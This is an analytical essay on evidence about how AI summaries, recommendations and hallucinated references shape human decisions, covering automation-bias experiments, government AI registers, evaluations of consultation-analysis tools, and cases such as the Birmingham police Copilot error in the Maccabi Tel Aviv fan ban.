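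Neither study separates persuasion from reframing. A participant who becomes more critical of social media may now believe that it causes more addiction than she had thought. Or she may have already known about the addiction and now weigh it more heavily against the pleasure of keeping in touch with friends. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about particular effects, including addiction and false information, and for an overall verdict. Comparing people who gave the same answers about the effects but different verdicts would begin to separate reframing from persuasion.

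Most of these assistants offered a sentence or two at a time. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), an experiment on gender bias in co-writing, cites earlier research in which longer suggestions had more influence on the opinions people expressed. Many officials now ask a model for a complete draft, which is the longest kind of suggestion. Complete drafts also leave officials less to write themselves, so they may be less likely to persuade themselves of an opinion by writing it.

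### A forecast after talking to ChatGPT or to colleagues

Researchers built a slant into the chatbots and writing assistants in those experiments. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, published in the *Harvard Business Review*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) instead tested an ordinary version of ChatGPT with nearly 300 managers and executives. The participants looked at recent share prices for the chip-maker Nvidia and predicted the price a month later. Half then asked ChatGPT questions while the other half talked to one another, and everyone could revise their forecast.

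The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than their original ones. Those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate. The experiment is valuable because its participants make business decisions for a living, and because it compared using AI with talking to colleagues, which AI often replaces. Dobra-Kiel's worry that AI shortens discussion within organisations is about the same replacement.

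The finding about accuracy is weaker than the sample of nearly 300 people suggests, because they all forecast the same share price over the same month. If the price had risen sharply, the optimists would have been more accurate and the finding would have been reversed. The changes in optimism and confidence are better evidence because they don't depend on what the price did. But they may be particular to Nvidia, whose share price had just risen spectacularly when the participants looked at its chart.

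The experiment can't reveal reframing, because a price forecast has a right answer and doesn't require anyone to weigh competing values. The researchers could have asked the executives to make a choice that does, such as how much of a pension fund to put into Nvidia, and checked whether those with the same forecast and the same confidence took different risks.

### Wrong advice about job applicants

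To find out how often people follow bad advice, researchers need a task with known answers. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, invented 16 CVs for a job at a car company, half of which met a list of criteria. Across five experiments, 1,403 students and human-resources employees judged each CV suitable or unsuitable. Some had no help, while the others saw the verdict of an earlier screening, which was right for three-quarters of the CVs. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

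| Participants | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 students | 68.2% | 72.7% | 57.6% |
| 242 human-resources employees | 68.2% | 71.4% | 55.9% |
| 328 students | 70.6% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
| 143 students, no time limit | 72.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| 320 students | 72.0% | 76.9% | 63.0% |

Wrong advice lowered participants' accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points, and correct advice raised it by 3 to 8. People made the wrong judgment about 40% of the time when the advice was wrong, but people with no advice were also wrong in about 30% of cases. Many of those who agreed with a wrong verdict would therefore have reached it without deferring to the advice.

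The advice was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Overall performance with and without advice differed significantly in only one comparison. In the first of the experiments with 328 or fewer students, those who saw AI advice with the relevant words highlighted were correct 74.4% of the time, against 70.6% without advice. The same highlighting produced no significant benefit when the researchers removed the time limit.

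A more accurate system would presumably have helped more. If the advice affected the human-resources employees the same way at other levels of accuracy, it would have had to be correct about 79% of the time for its benefits to offset its harms. For the 328 students, the figure would be about 55%. An employer can't tell from a screening tool's error rate alone whether it will help, because that also depends on how good the staff are and how readily they take its advice.

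The employees were no better than students at rejecting wrong advice, although they had only about three years' experience on average. The stated source of the advice also made little difference. In the experiments behind the table's first two rows, the researchers told some participants that the advice came from a recruiting program and others that it came from a new colleague. Students did slightly better with the colleague's advice, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' attitudes and experience. Employees showed no significant difference.

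These experiments best isolate people's tendency to follow an AI system's verdict. The criteria were fixed, so participants had no priorities to reconsider, and everyone could check the verdict against the CV. These conditions also made the task much simpler than choosing between candidates who meet different criteria, where a system's ranking might change what a recruiter looks for.

### Advice that matches a stereotype

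In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people rely more on an algorithm than on a human expert when other information casts doubt on the advice. They found no evidence of this in three experiments in the Netherlands. The participants in the third experiment were civil servants, which makes it more relevant to public decisions than most research on automation bias.

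This result is compatible with the CV experiments because the two studies used different comparisons. Cecil and colleagues show that people do worse with wrong advice than with no advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc show that people are no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from a person. If a council replaced an unreliable analyst with an unreliable system, its councillors might rely on the summary about as much as before, but the summary would still be unreliable.

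In their second experiment, members of the public were more likely to adopt advice when it agreed with a stereotype about the group that the person in the case belonged to. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and they found it with both human and algorithmic advice. This pattern undermines the assumption that a human reviewer will correct an algorithm's unfairness. If reviewers accept harsh advice about minority applicants and question harsh advice about everyone else, their corrections will make the outcome less fair even if the algorithm treats both groups alike.

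The civil servants did not show the same pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran that experiment shortly after a national scandal over the authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, and they suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but officials may also differ from the public for other reasons, or the second experiment's result may have been a fluke. Selective adherence remains possible among the people who actually make such decisions, but the best available test did not confirm it.

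People can also accept advice that contradicts a stereotype. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose personality traits for men and women, first alone and then with AI recommendations. Recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes made the choices more stereotyped, and those that challenged the stereotypes reversed the bias. The effect was about the same size whether or not the recommendation came with a short character description, written by ChatGPT, to explain the choice.

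If selective adherence were strong everywhere, the challenging recommendations should have had much less effect. But choosing traits for an imaginary person has no right answer and no consequences, so participants had little reason to resist either kind of recommendation. They may have copied the recommendations without changing their view of men or women. Still, the experiment suggests that a system could reduce a reviewer's bias as well as increase it.

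### A test for the council's summary

Green and Chen's method could be adapted to a consultation. Researchers would write two accurate summaries of the same letters, both containing the same facts, but organise one around parking and the other around disabled access. Some councillors would read one summary and estimate, for example, how many residents would struggle to reach the clinic. Others would read one summary and vote on the closure. If the two summaries led to the same estimates but different votes, the framing would be the most likely cause of the difference.

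Such an experiment would need far more councillors than one town has. Suppose the choice of summary moved support for the closure from 50% to 60%, enough to change the outcome of many votes. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 390 voters for each summary, and more people to make the estimates. This is one reason many researchers recruit the public online.

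Green and Chen got more information from each participant by asking for 30 separate decisions. Judges, loan officers and recruiters handle enough similar cases for researchers to do the same with them. Researchers can't do this with a council deciding whether to close its main street, because it makes that decision only once.

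## Registers, field studies and surveys of systems in use

Researchers who want to study AI in offices first need to know which offices use it. Some governments now publish lists of their AI systems. Canada's federal AI Register, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems in 42 organisations. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines every entry to see what the public can learn from the register and what is missing from it.

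### What Canada's register covers

One of the four researchers read the entries and coded recurring patterns, and the team then revised the codes together. They used a framework that covers the algorithm, the bureaucracy around it and the discretion of the staff who use it. They didn't measure how consistently different readers would have coded the same entries. This matters for claims about what the entries emphasise or play down, which rest on the team's reading, but it matters little for figures taken straight from the register's fields, such as the 86.3% of systems meant for government employees.

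A system for internal use can still seriously affect the public. The border agency's name-matching tool, SSAName3, ranks possible matches and flags high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry barely explains how officers use the flags, so a reader can't tell whether a flag is a hint or automatically leads to a check.

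Many of the other systems retrieve, summarise or draft documents. Das and colleagues argue that these tools shift officials' discretion "from interpretation to verification". An official who used to read a file and work out what it was about now checks an account that a system has written. Another tool highlights "essential details" for officers who assess the labour-market case for hiring foreign workers. An officer can confirm that each highlighted detail is accurate without asking why the system highlighted those and not others.

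The researchers add that such tools narrow the range of perspectives in casework and policy analysis. The claim is plausible and fits March and Simon's account of uncertainty absorption, but they inferred it from short descriptions of the tools and did not watch anyone use them.

The entries contain little information about error. Some describe a system as a pilot or an experiment, so readers can at least tell that it is unproven. Others stress accuracy and reliability in tasks where mistakes are common, such as checking identity documents. Many entries for systems that summarise or classify material mention no limitations. Few explain how departments train staff to interpret the output or recognise a failure.

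These gaps don't prove that departments neglect training, because the fields that Das and colleagues list leave no obvious place to describe training or doubts. Those fields include a system's users, status, capabilities, data sources and results. A register with different questions might have produced different answers, which matters for proposals to use registers as a safeguard.

Some systems may also be missing from the register. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, a tool that immigration officials have used to process visa and permit applications, although it may appear under another name. They also cite a study of 303 automated tools in Canada that found published government assessments for only 4%.

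The register is more useful for showing which departments share tools. Several departments have adopted or adapted CANChat, a chatbot from the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, and Microsoft supplied 46 of the listed systems. Departments that share a tool could make the same mistakes, as in the example of the five ministries. But two products from one vendor may use different models, and the register doesn't show whether their errors coincide.

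### Counting uses in the United States

The United States reports much larger numbers. Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) cites a 2025 federal inventory that lists 3,611 uses of AI. Agencies designated 445 of them, or about 12%, as high-impact.

Such a count shows that AI is common in government, but it gives the same weight to a tool that one analyst tries occasionally and a tool that summarises every claim an agency receives. It can't show how often officials read the underlying documents, or what they would have concluded without the system. The American total is almost nine times Canada's, but the two governments differ in size and may count differently, so the ratio doesn't measure AI's relative influence in them.

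The wording of a register entry can also hide the fact that a tool interprets information. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists a tool called Consult that uses AI to "automatically extract patterns and topics" from consultation responses. The word "extract" suggests that the topics are already in the responses and that any competent analyst would find the same ones.

### How well Consult matches its reviewers

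Consult does the same job for British government departments as the council's system does for the town. It proposes themes for each question, officials edit the list, and a language model then labels every response with the themes it mentions. Evaluators use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, to compare the system's labels with those of human reviewers. The score falls when the system adds a theme the reviewer rejects or misses one the reviewer finds. If a reviewer labels the clinic letter both "parking" and "disabled access" and the system labels it only "parking", the letter scores 0.67.

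In *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. It scored 0.76 and ranked the themes in almost the same order as expert reviewers did. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 on a review of the water industry, while human reviewers scored 0.74 against one another.

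The largest of these tests is the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The incubator, the government team that built Consult, had 125 people check the labels on 87,738 responses to a consultation on health and disability benefits. The reviewers left the labels unchanged on 73% of responses in the main phase. Performance did not differ between disabled and non-disabled respondents.

The Department for Transport has a similar tool, the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), which it developed with the Alan Turing Institute. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) includes one test in which people labelled responses without seeing the system's labels and another in which they corrected its work.

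| Test | Did reviewers see the AI's labels first? | AI against reviewers (F1) | Reviewers against each other (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 | None given |
| Consult, water industry | Yes | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.816 | 0.710 |
| CAT, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 | None given |
| CAT, separate human labelling | No | 0.75 | None given |

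The Incubator for AI concludes from its scores that Consult is at least as good as a human process. The design makes that result easy to obtain. Suppose two reviewers start from the system's labels on 100 letters, and each corrects a different 20. Each reviewer agrees with the system on 80 letters, but they agree with each other on only 60. The system would score higher than the reviewers even if all 40 corrections were right and each reviewer had missed half the errors. It would score lower only if both reviewers tended to make the same corrections.

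The two figures for disability benefits also come from different phases of the evaluation. Between the phases, policy experts commented on the themes, so the list of themes the reviewers used may have changed. The results for responses sent through a campaign website suggest how much this can affect the scores. In the first phase, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against its reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, Consult scored about 0.86.

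People who start from someone else's answer tend to stay close to it, which is called anchoring. The Department for Transport acknowledges this risk and found much lower agreement when people worked independently (0.75 against 0.93). Anchoring probably explains some of that gap, but the two tests used different consultations and different kinds of theme list, so it is impossible to tell how much. On a subset of questions, the CAT agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, or better.

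The time reviewers spent is also relevant to anchoring. The median check of Consult's labels took 19 seconds, although reviewers spent longer on longer responses. That may be enough time to confirm that a short response is about parking, but it leaves little time to consider whether "parking" was a sensible heading.

### Choosing the themes and finding rare ones

Labelling responses with an agreed list of themes is closer to processing than drawing up the list is. The CAT's developers also tested how well it drew up lists, by comparing its themes with 165 that people had written independently. The CAT found 124 of them (75%), but half of its own themes matched nothing on the human lists. The Department for Transport suggests that these could be themes the people had missed, themes they thought too minor to list, or inventions by the model. Its test couldn't distinguish between these possibilities.

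That uncertainty is hard to avoid when the task is interpretation. The department found that some older human analyses used very broad headings, such as "Benefits (general)", where the CAT listed specific benefits. A minister might draw different conclusions from the two lists even if both were accurate.

For the council, the hardest test is whether the CAT finds the single letter about flooding. The CAT has a feature that looks for "golden insights", which are rare points that may matter to policy even though only a few people raise them. In live use, the CAT had already found 90% of the golden insights on the final lists that officials approved. But officials drew up those lists by reviewing the CAT's suggestions and reading a random sample of responses. If the CAT missed a rare point, the sample would probably miss it too, and the 90% figure would not reflect the omission.

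In Consult's evaluation, reviewers could mark a response "None of the above" if it made a substantive point that no theme covered, and they did so for 4.5% of responses. The Incubator for AI takes this low figure as reassurance that its themes missed nothing common. In the council's consultation, 4.5% would be 180 letters, including the flood warning. The incubator also measured whether errors changed the order of the themes, and found that themes moved by half a place on average. It left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses to a question, so this result doesn't cover rare warnings either.

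Consult could not choose "None of the above" itself. This matters because DSIT announced that officials would soon stop reviewing every response to major consultations analysed by Consult. They would still review the themes and could search the responses on a dashboard. An official might find the flood letter by searching for "flood", but only if she already suspected a problem.

The savings are large enough to explain why departments accept this risk. The Department for Transport estimates that the CAT cuts the cost of a medium-sized consultation by 50% to 70%. It also notes that the CAT processes every response, while human teams sometimes read only a sample when a consultation is very large.

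Even a perfect F1 score wouldn't show whether the system affects policy, because it compares labels, not decisions.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two tools for asylum caseworkers. One summarises interview transcripts, and the other finds and summarises policy information about applicants' home countries. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, a UK immigration information service, both tools do more than index the sources because they "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider". Caseworkers decide individual cases, so a misleading summary could affect someone's right to stay in the country.

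The pilots ran from May to December 2024, and EIN reports that the interview summaries saved an average of 23 minutes per case. But before the pilot began, specialists checked every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The pilot therefore shows how people work with summaries that experts have already screened. The Home Office would lose some of the time saved if it kept the screening in everyday use, but without it caseworkers would have to find the faulty summaries themselves.

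Caseworkers might find it difficult to check an AI tool's summaries of transcripts in asylum cases. Byline Times (2025) cites a report by the news outlet Context that half the caseworkers who tested the tool said it gave them incorrect information. Some also said the summaries lacked references to the transcript, which would make checking slower. In an answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page, a minister said that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries and that the tool was not yet in operational use. A separate policy search tool was already available to all asylum decision-makers, according to the Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment*.

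Measuring time saved and caseworkers' confidence helps managers, but neither measure shows whether a summary changed a decision. A caseworker could be fully confident in an accurate summary that gave only two lines to the threat that made the applicant flee. A better test would be to randomly provide or withhold summaries in similar cases and compare the grants and refusals.

### What judges did with risk scores

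Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores and concluded that the scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They didn't search the literature systematically, and most of the evidence comes from the United States.

The strongest evidence is the randomised trial of the pretrial safety score, which covered 1,891 cases. When the score was available, the court followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but the court's rates of wrongly detaining or releasing people, as measured by reoffending, did not change significantly. The court would have made many of the same decisions without the score, so the 70% figure doesn't measure the score's influence.

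The trial can't rule out a small effect. If the cases were split evenly and the outcome occurred in about 30% of them, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about six percentage points. A smaller change could affect many people in a busy court system. Individual decisions might also change while the error rate stays the same, if the changes cancel out.

Studies without random assignment suggest a larger effect. Viljoen and colleagues, whose work the review summarises, combined 22 of them and found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower where courts used risk tools. With that reduction, a court that would otherwise have jailed half its defendants would jail about 39%, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the reduction small. But the evidence is weak, because more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias and a court that adopts a risk tool may introduce other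 reforms at the same time.

Judges often override the scores. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that the recommendations affected sentences less over time. They also found that judges' departures from the recommendations were associated with longer sentences for Black offenders. That pattern resembles selective adherence, the tendency to accept advice that fits a stereotype, though the data don't show what the judges were thinking.

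Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that a minority improved on the algorithm's recommendations by overriding them. These judges were much less likely to release defendants facing violent charges. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether a defendant will misbehave. A high override rate may therefore mean that judges are using information the algorithm lacks or giving weight to something irrelevant.

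Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this record should ease fears of automation bias in the courts, and it does count against the idea that judges simply obey a score. But most of these tools are simple formulas that use a few facts, such as age and criminal history, to answer one question. The judge also has the case file and can hear from both sides. An AI summary might replace much of the judge's own reading of the file, so these results may not apply to AI summaries.

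### What executives and officials report about themselves

Surveys reach far more people than field trials. Associations Now's *Can AI Make Executive Decisions?* reports a survey in which 62% of UK executives said they use AI to make most of their decisions, and 46% said they rely on it more than on colleagues' advice. The survey came from Confluent, which sells software for processing live data and so has a commercial interest in its report's argument that leaders trust their gut too often and need to act faster on data.

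The wording of the question adds to the uncertainty. An executive might "use AI to make" a decision by asking a chatbot for a market figure, having it summarise a board paper or accepting its recommendation, and AI's influence differs greatly between these uses. The same article cites a report by the consultancy PwC in which only 14% of workers used AI daily. That doesn't contradict the 62% figure, because workers and executives are different groups, but it is a reason not to treat 62% as a measure of how most organisations decide.

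Official surveys of a particular tool's users have clearer questions but can be very small. The Department for Transport surveyed 15 users of the CAT, and all of them said they were likely or very likely to recommend it. This shows that the users liked the tool, but they could hardly have reported important letters that both they and the CAT had missed.

A larger survey would have the same problem. To report that a summary changed her decision, an official has to know what she would have decided without it, but she made the decision only once, with the summary. Suppose AI summaries change the decisions of 20% of officials, and 30% of those affected notice, the same share that spotted a contrary slant in Jakesch and colleagues' writing experiment. Even if every official answered honestly, only 6% would report that AI had influenced their decision.

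People also misjudge what influences them when no AI is involved. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In American trademark cases, courts applied tests with up to thirteen factors, but only two seemed to matter. Researchers who only asked these judges how they decided would have recorded the longer lists of factors.

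Officials can report some things more reliably, such as which tools they have and what they use them for, unless they fear that admitting they use them will make them look lazy. Researchers can check part of what officials report against software logs. Consult recorded when reviewers opened each response, so its evaluators know that the median check took 19 seconds. The council's system could record how often councillors opened the letters behind a theme. If nobody opened any before the vote, the councillors relied on the summary for what residents had written, even if they said otherwise in a later survey.

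## Case reports of decisions that relied on AI-produced information

When a decision causes a scandal, inspectors and parliamentary committees can demand emails, drafts and recordings that surveys don't cover. There is an unusually full record of this kind for a decision made in Birmingham on 16 October 2025, when a safety committee barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from their team's match against Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. In a report it later wrote to support the ban, the force included a reference from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place.

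### From the police to the ban

Birmingham City Council had the formal power to exclude the fans because it issues the ground's safety certificate. It took advice from a Safety Advisory Group (SAG), in which the council, the police and other bodies discuss an event's risks. The SAG relied on the police. The Home Affairs Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the Home Office, found in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) that the force's input was the main influence on the decision. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the council had formal authority, but the police had much of the real authority.

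The force had first planned to let the fans in but changed its mind after a video call on 1 October with Dutch commanders who had dealt with violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. The Dutch said they would never want the club to play in Amsterdam again, although they later explained that they were referring to the disorder on both sides. Nobody recorded the call, and the British officer on it disposed of his handwritten notes after turning them into an email, so nobody can now establish exactly what the Dutch told him.

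The order of events after that call matters because the false match entered the record late. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), a letter to the Home Secretary from Sir Andy Cooke as chief inspector of constabulary, describes each step separately.

| October 2025 | What the police told the SAG | What the SAG did |
|---|---|---|
| 7th | An oral briefing with no material inaccuracy apart from one about flags | Discussed the risks; two days later its chair asked for a clearer rationale |
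| 10th | A letter with false claims about Amsterdam | Did not meet until the 16th |
| 16th | An oral briefing that left those claims out | Decided on the ban |
| 24th | A written report that repeated the false claims and added more, including the West Ham match | Reconsidered the ban, which stayed in place |

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October. He linked only one to AI, the West Ham match, relying on an interviewee who called it "an AI hallucination". Most of the others exaggerated real events. According to the police, 500 to 600 Maccabi fans had torn down Palestinian flags, seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers and thrown innocent people into the river. Cooke's inspectors found records of three incidents involving flags and one report of an assault on a driver. The person in the water was a Maccabi supporter, whom members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently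 thrown into a canal.

Some of these errors came from ordinary mishandling of information. The police wrote that 5,000 Dutch officers had responded to the disorder. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 only as the number on duty in Paris for a different match. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, later called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption". The police also combined several sources into a claim that more than 200 of the fans had links to the Israeli military, and presented it as fact.

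Copilot may have contributed more than the imaginary match, however. After seeing confidential evidence, the Home Affairs Committee concluded that some of the main claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and that some AI-generated material was already in the letter of 10 October. The committee doesn't identify the source of each claim, which would be hard to do. For example, the letter gave the number of Dutch officers as 2,000. The MPs list this figure among the letter's questionable claims, but the force's own records attribute it to the Dutch commanders.

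### Three explanations in six weeks

In late November, *The Sunday Times* reported that Dutch police did not recognise parts of the force's account. On 1 December, Guildford told the Home Affairs Committee that the West Ham match had come from "social media scraping", not from AI. On 6 January 2026, he told the MPs that the force did not use AI and that an officer had found the match through a Google search. On 12 January, he wrote to the committee that the match had come from Copilot. He apologised and said he had honestly believed his earlier answer.

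The committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the MPs criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in failing to find out. They also saw evidence suggesting that whoever used Copilot was not authorised to. A log of the searches might have settled the question before the first hearing.

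Cooke's letter appeared on 14 January, and the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said the same day that she had no confidence in Guildford, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has 'no confidence' in police chief* (2026). Guildford retired within days. Jacques (2026), in *IOPC will not rule out conduct investigations*, quotes him as blaming a "political and media frenzy" that had become detrimental to the force. The force suspended its officers' use of Copilot, and Police Oracle's *Police chief 'absolutely determined' to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026) reports that the suspension was still in place in March. The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

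### What would have been different without Copilot

Maccabi Tel Aviv's fans would probably still have had no tickets if the report had left out the West Ham match. The SAG had decided on the ban about a week before the match appeared in writing. The sentence that Cooke quotes also gives only the opponent, the competition and the date, none of which is a reason to exclude fans. The report could in principle still have affected the outcome, because the SAG's chair intended to use it to reconsider the ban from scratch. But by then Maccabi Tel Aviv had announced that it would turn down tickets for its fans even if Birmingham offered them.

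The claims in the letter of 10 October are harder to dismiss because they reached the SAG's chair after the chair had asked for better reasons and before the SAG decided. The police did not repeat them at the meeting on 16 October, but Cooke says that the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they chose what to recommend. But the chair's request on 9 October shows that the force already wanted to keep the fans out. Neither Cooke nor the committee gives the date of the Copilot search, so the search may have helped the police form that preference or only helped them defend it.

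The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious allegations against police officers, gives more weight to the later document. In an August update, the IOPC (2026) said that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the ban. Cooke's account is the better guide to when the SAG decided, because his inspectors watched recordings of the earlier meetings, and on that account the briefing can only have underpinned the choice to keep the ban.

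Cooke's explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs. The police also had reasons for concern that did not come from AI. The force had faced significant disorder from Legia Warsaw fans in 2023, and reliable intelligence suggested that some local people were urging others to arm themselves before the match. But the force was selective about whom it asked. In a Commons statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), the Home Secretary said that the force had not spoken to police in Greece, Ukraine or Denmark, where Maccabi had played more recently and more peacefully.

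The force also chose which danger to stress. Its intelligence indicated that the Maccabi fans both posed a danger and faced one, but its evidence to the SAG concentrated on the danger they posed. If the force had briefed the SAG on threats to the fans, the SAG might have discussed how to protect them, perhaps by keeping them apart from home fans and local residents throughout the visit, a method the police already knew. People chose what to stress, and no document made public so far suggests that Copilot did.

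Copilot's errors matched the interpretation the police already held, which may be why nobody caught them. Cooke found that some of the material in the written report had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. But the same officers also let through exaggerations made by people, so the case is weak evidence of automation bias. It doesn't show that the police trusted a machine more than they trusted one another.

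The false match probably mattered most after the ban. Police can defend exaggerated accounts of a riot as a matter of judgment, at least for a while, but not a reference to a match that never happened. The error gave reporters and MPs a simple question to ask about the whole document, and Guildford's wrong answers damaged him more than the misreported fixture could have alone.

### Who answered for what

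The scrutiny of the ban involved several forums, each with different powers.

| Who answered | Forum | Subject | Result by late summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief constable | Home Affairs Committee | The evidence for the ban and the use of AI | An apology and severe criticism, but no finding of intent to mislead |
| The force | Inspectorate, reporting to the Home Secretary | How it gathered and presented intelligence | Findings of inaccuracy, confirmation bias and poor record keeping |
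| Former chief constable, three officers and a staff member | IOPC | Their individual conduct | Investigations under way, with no findings yet |
| Council and SAG | Home Affairs Committee | Accepting the police case with too little challenge | Criticism; the council commissioned a review of its SAGs |
| Police and crime commissioner | Home Affairs Committee | Whether he held the chief constable to account | Criticism for putting the chief constable's defence first |

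The commissioner, Simon Foster, had a duty to oversee the force, but he told the MPs that accountability and liability for the ban lay with the SAG. The SAG had relied on the police, whose chief constable had relied on his officers, and someone below them had relied on Microsoft Copilot. The committee's witnesses included ministers, police officers and council officials, but nobody from Microsoft.

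The MPs did not accept that relying on an expert excused the SAG. The disorder in Amsterdam was a matter of public record, so its members could have compared the police account with Dutch reports without any knowledge of AI or any reason to suspect that Copilot was involved. The committee was also concerned that the SAG could consider only narrow questions of safety and was poorly equipped to weigh the wider effects on the community.

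The staff member is under investigation for allegedly taking inaccurate information from AI searches and doing nothing to keep it out of briefings. Investigating only this person, the most junior involved, could have made them a moral crumple zone, but the IOPC is also investigating the former chief constable and a senior officer for possible gross misconduct. Their alleged failures concern the accuracy and balance of the whole briefing, whatever the source of each claim.

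### Invented sources in Australia and Norway

In 2025, Deloitte refunded part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a report to Australia's employment department. The report reviewed a system that automates penalties for jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist, including a book attributed to a colleague of his. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte published a corrected version disclosing that the firm had used a language model, and the department said the recommendations had not changed.

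That reassurance leaves unclear whether the references had supported the recommendations. If they had, removing them should have weakened the case, and if they hadn't, the bibliography had made the analysis look better supported to the department than it was. Replacing them also couldn't show whether the model had affected which problems the authors emphasised. Deloitte answered to its client under a contract, and the refund was a consequence in Bovens's sense, but the jobseekers whom the system penalised were not party to that contract.

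Earlier the same year, the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø was considering closing some of its schools. Parents facing the loss of a local school had good reason to look closely at the evidence. Before councillors had voted, journalists discovered that a report by the municipality's administration cited research that did not exist. The municipality admitted that staff had used AI, and it halted the process.

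In Tromsø, unlike in Birmingham, elected councillors had yet to make the decision that the invented research was used to support, so correcting it could still affect their choice. An invented study of how school closures affect children could also influence a decision far more than an invented match against West Ham. But because the municipality stopped the process before the councillors decided, nobody can say whether they would have relied on the research or closed the schools for financial reasons anyway.

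### Disputed evidence about targeting in Gaza

Much less is publicly known about military decisions. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* into Lavender, a system that the Israeli military had allegedly used in Gaza. According to six anonymous intelligence officers who spoke to him, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and the army used it despite knowing that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

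Taken at face value, these figures imply that about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. At twenty seconds each, people would have spent about 206 hours checking all 37,000. But these estimates combine figures from different witnesses, and a mark on a list did not always lead to a strike.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently. The military and the officers therefore disagree about what the system does as well as how carefully people check it. In the military's account, Lavender mostly retrieves information for analysts to interpret, whereas the officers describe a system that supplies the interpretation that a man is a militant, with a human check that does little to test it.

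Even a database can involve interpretation if its rules determine which phone calls or contacts count as a link between two people. Calling the system a database therefore wouldn't settle the argument, and neither would having an analyst involved. An independent investigator would need the target files, a record of how long each analyst spent on them, and the reasons for approving or rejecting each person. Without those, outsiders have only anonymous testimony, which they can't test, and a denial from an institution with an obvious interest in the answer.

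In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew some services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry after a review prompted by press reports that the military had stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The review covered Microsoft's own services and didn't examine whether officers had relied on Lavender's outputs or how many of those outputs were wrong.

### Which cases come to light

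Anybody could check whether the invented match, book and research existed. West Ham's fixtures are public, and a library catalogue can show that a book doesn't exist. An accurate but slanted summary contains no such error, so the known cases probably under-represent framing.

Suppose 100 decisions rely on an invented fact and another 100 rely on an accurate but slanted summary. If outsiders discover 30% of the first kind and 1% of the second, the public record will contain 30 cases of invention and one of slant. Anyone judging by the record would think invention was 30 times as common. These percentages are hypothetical because nobody knows the real ones, but the record would make invention look too common relative to slant whenever invention was much more likely to be discovered.

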